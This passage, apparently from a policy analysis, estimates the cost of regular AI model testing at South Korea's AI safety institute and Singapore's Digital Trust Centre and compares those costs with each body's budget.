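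At the same prices, South Korea's institute appears underfunded for regular testing. Evaluating eight models a year would cost about 3.5 billion won ($2.4 million), and 30 staff at 150 million won each would cost 4.5 billion won ($3.1 million). That would leave 0.9 billion won of its 8.9 billion won budget for everything else, slightly less than the price of one new server. If its host, ETRI, pays the salaries separately, the institute would have 5.4 billion won left after testing.

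In Singapore, a team of eight with the same workload would cost about S$4.4 million ($3.3 million) a year, assuming S$150,000 per person. That is 44% of the Digital Trust Centre's average annual grant. If the centre spends between a quarter and half of the grant on AI safety, one testing team would use nearly all of that money or exceed it.
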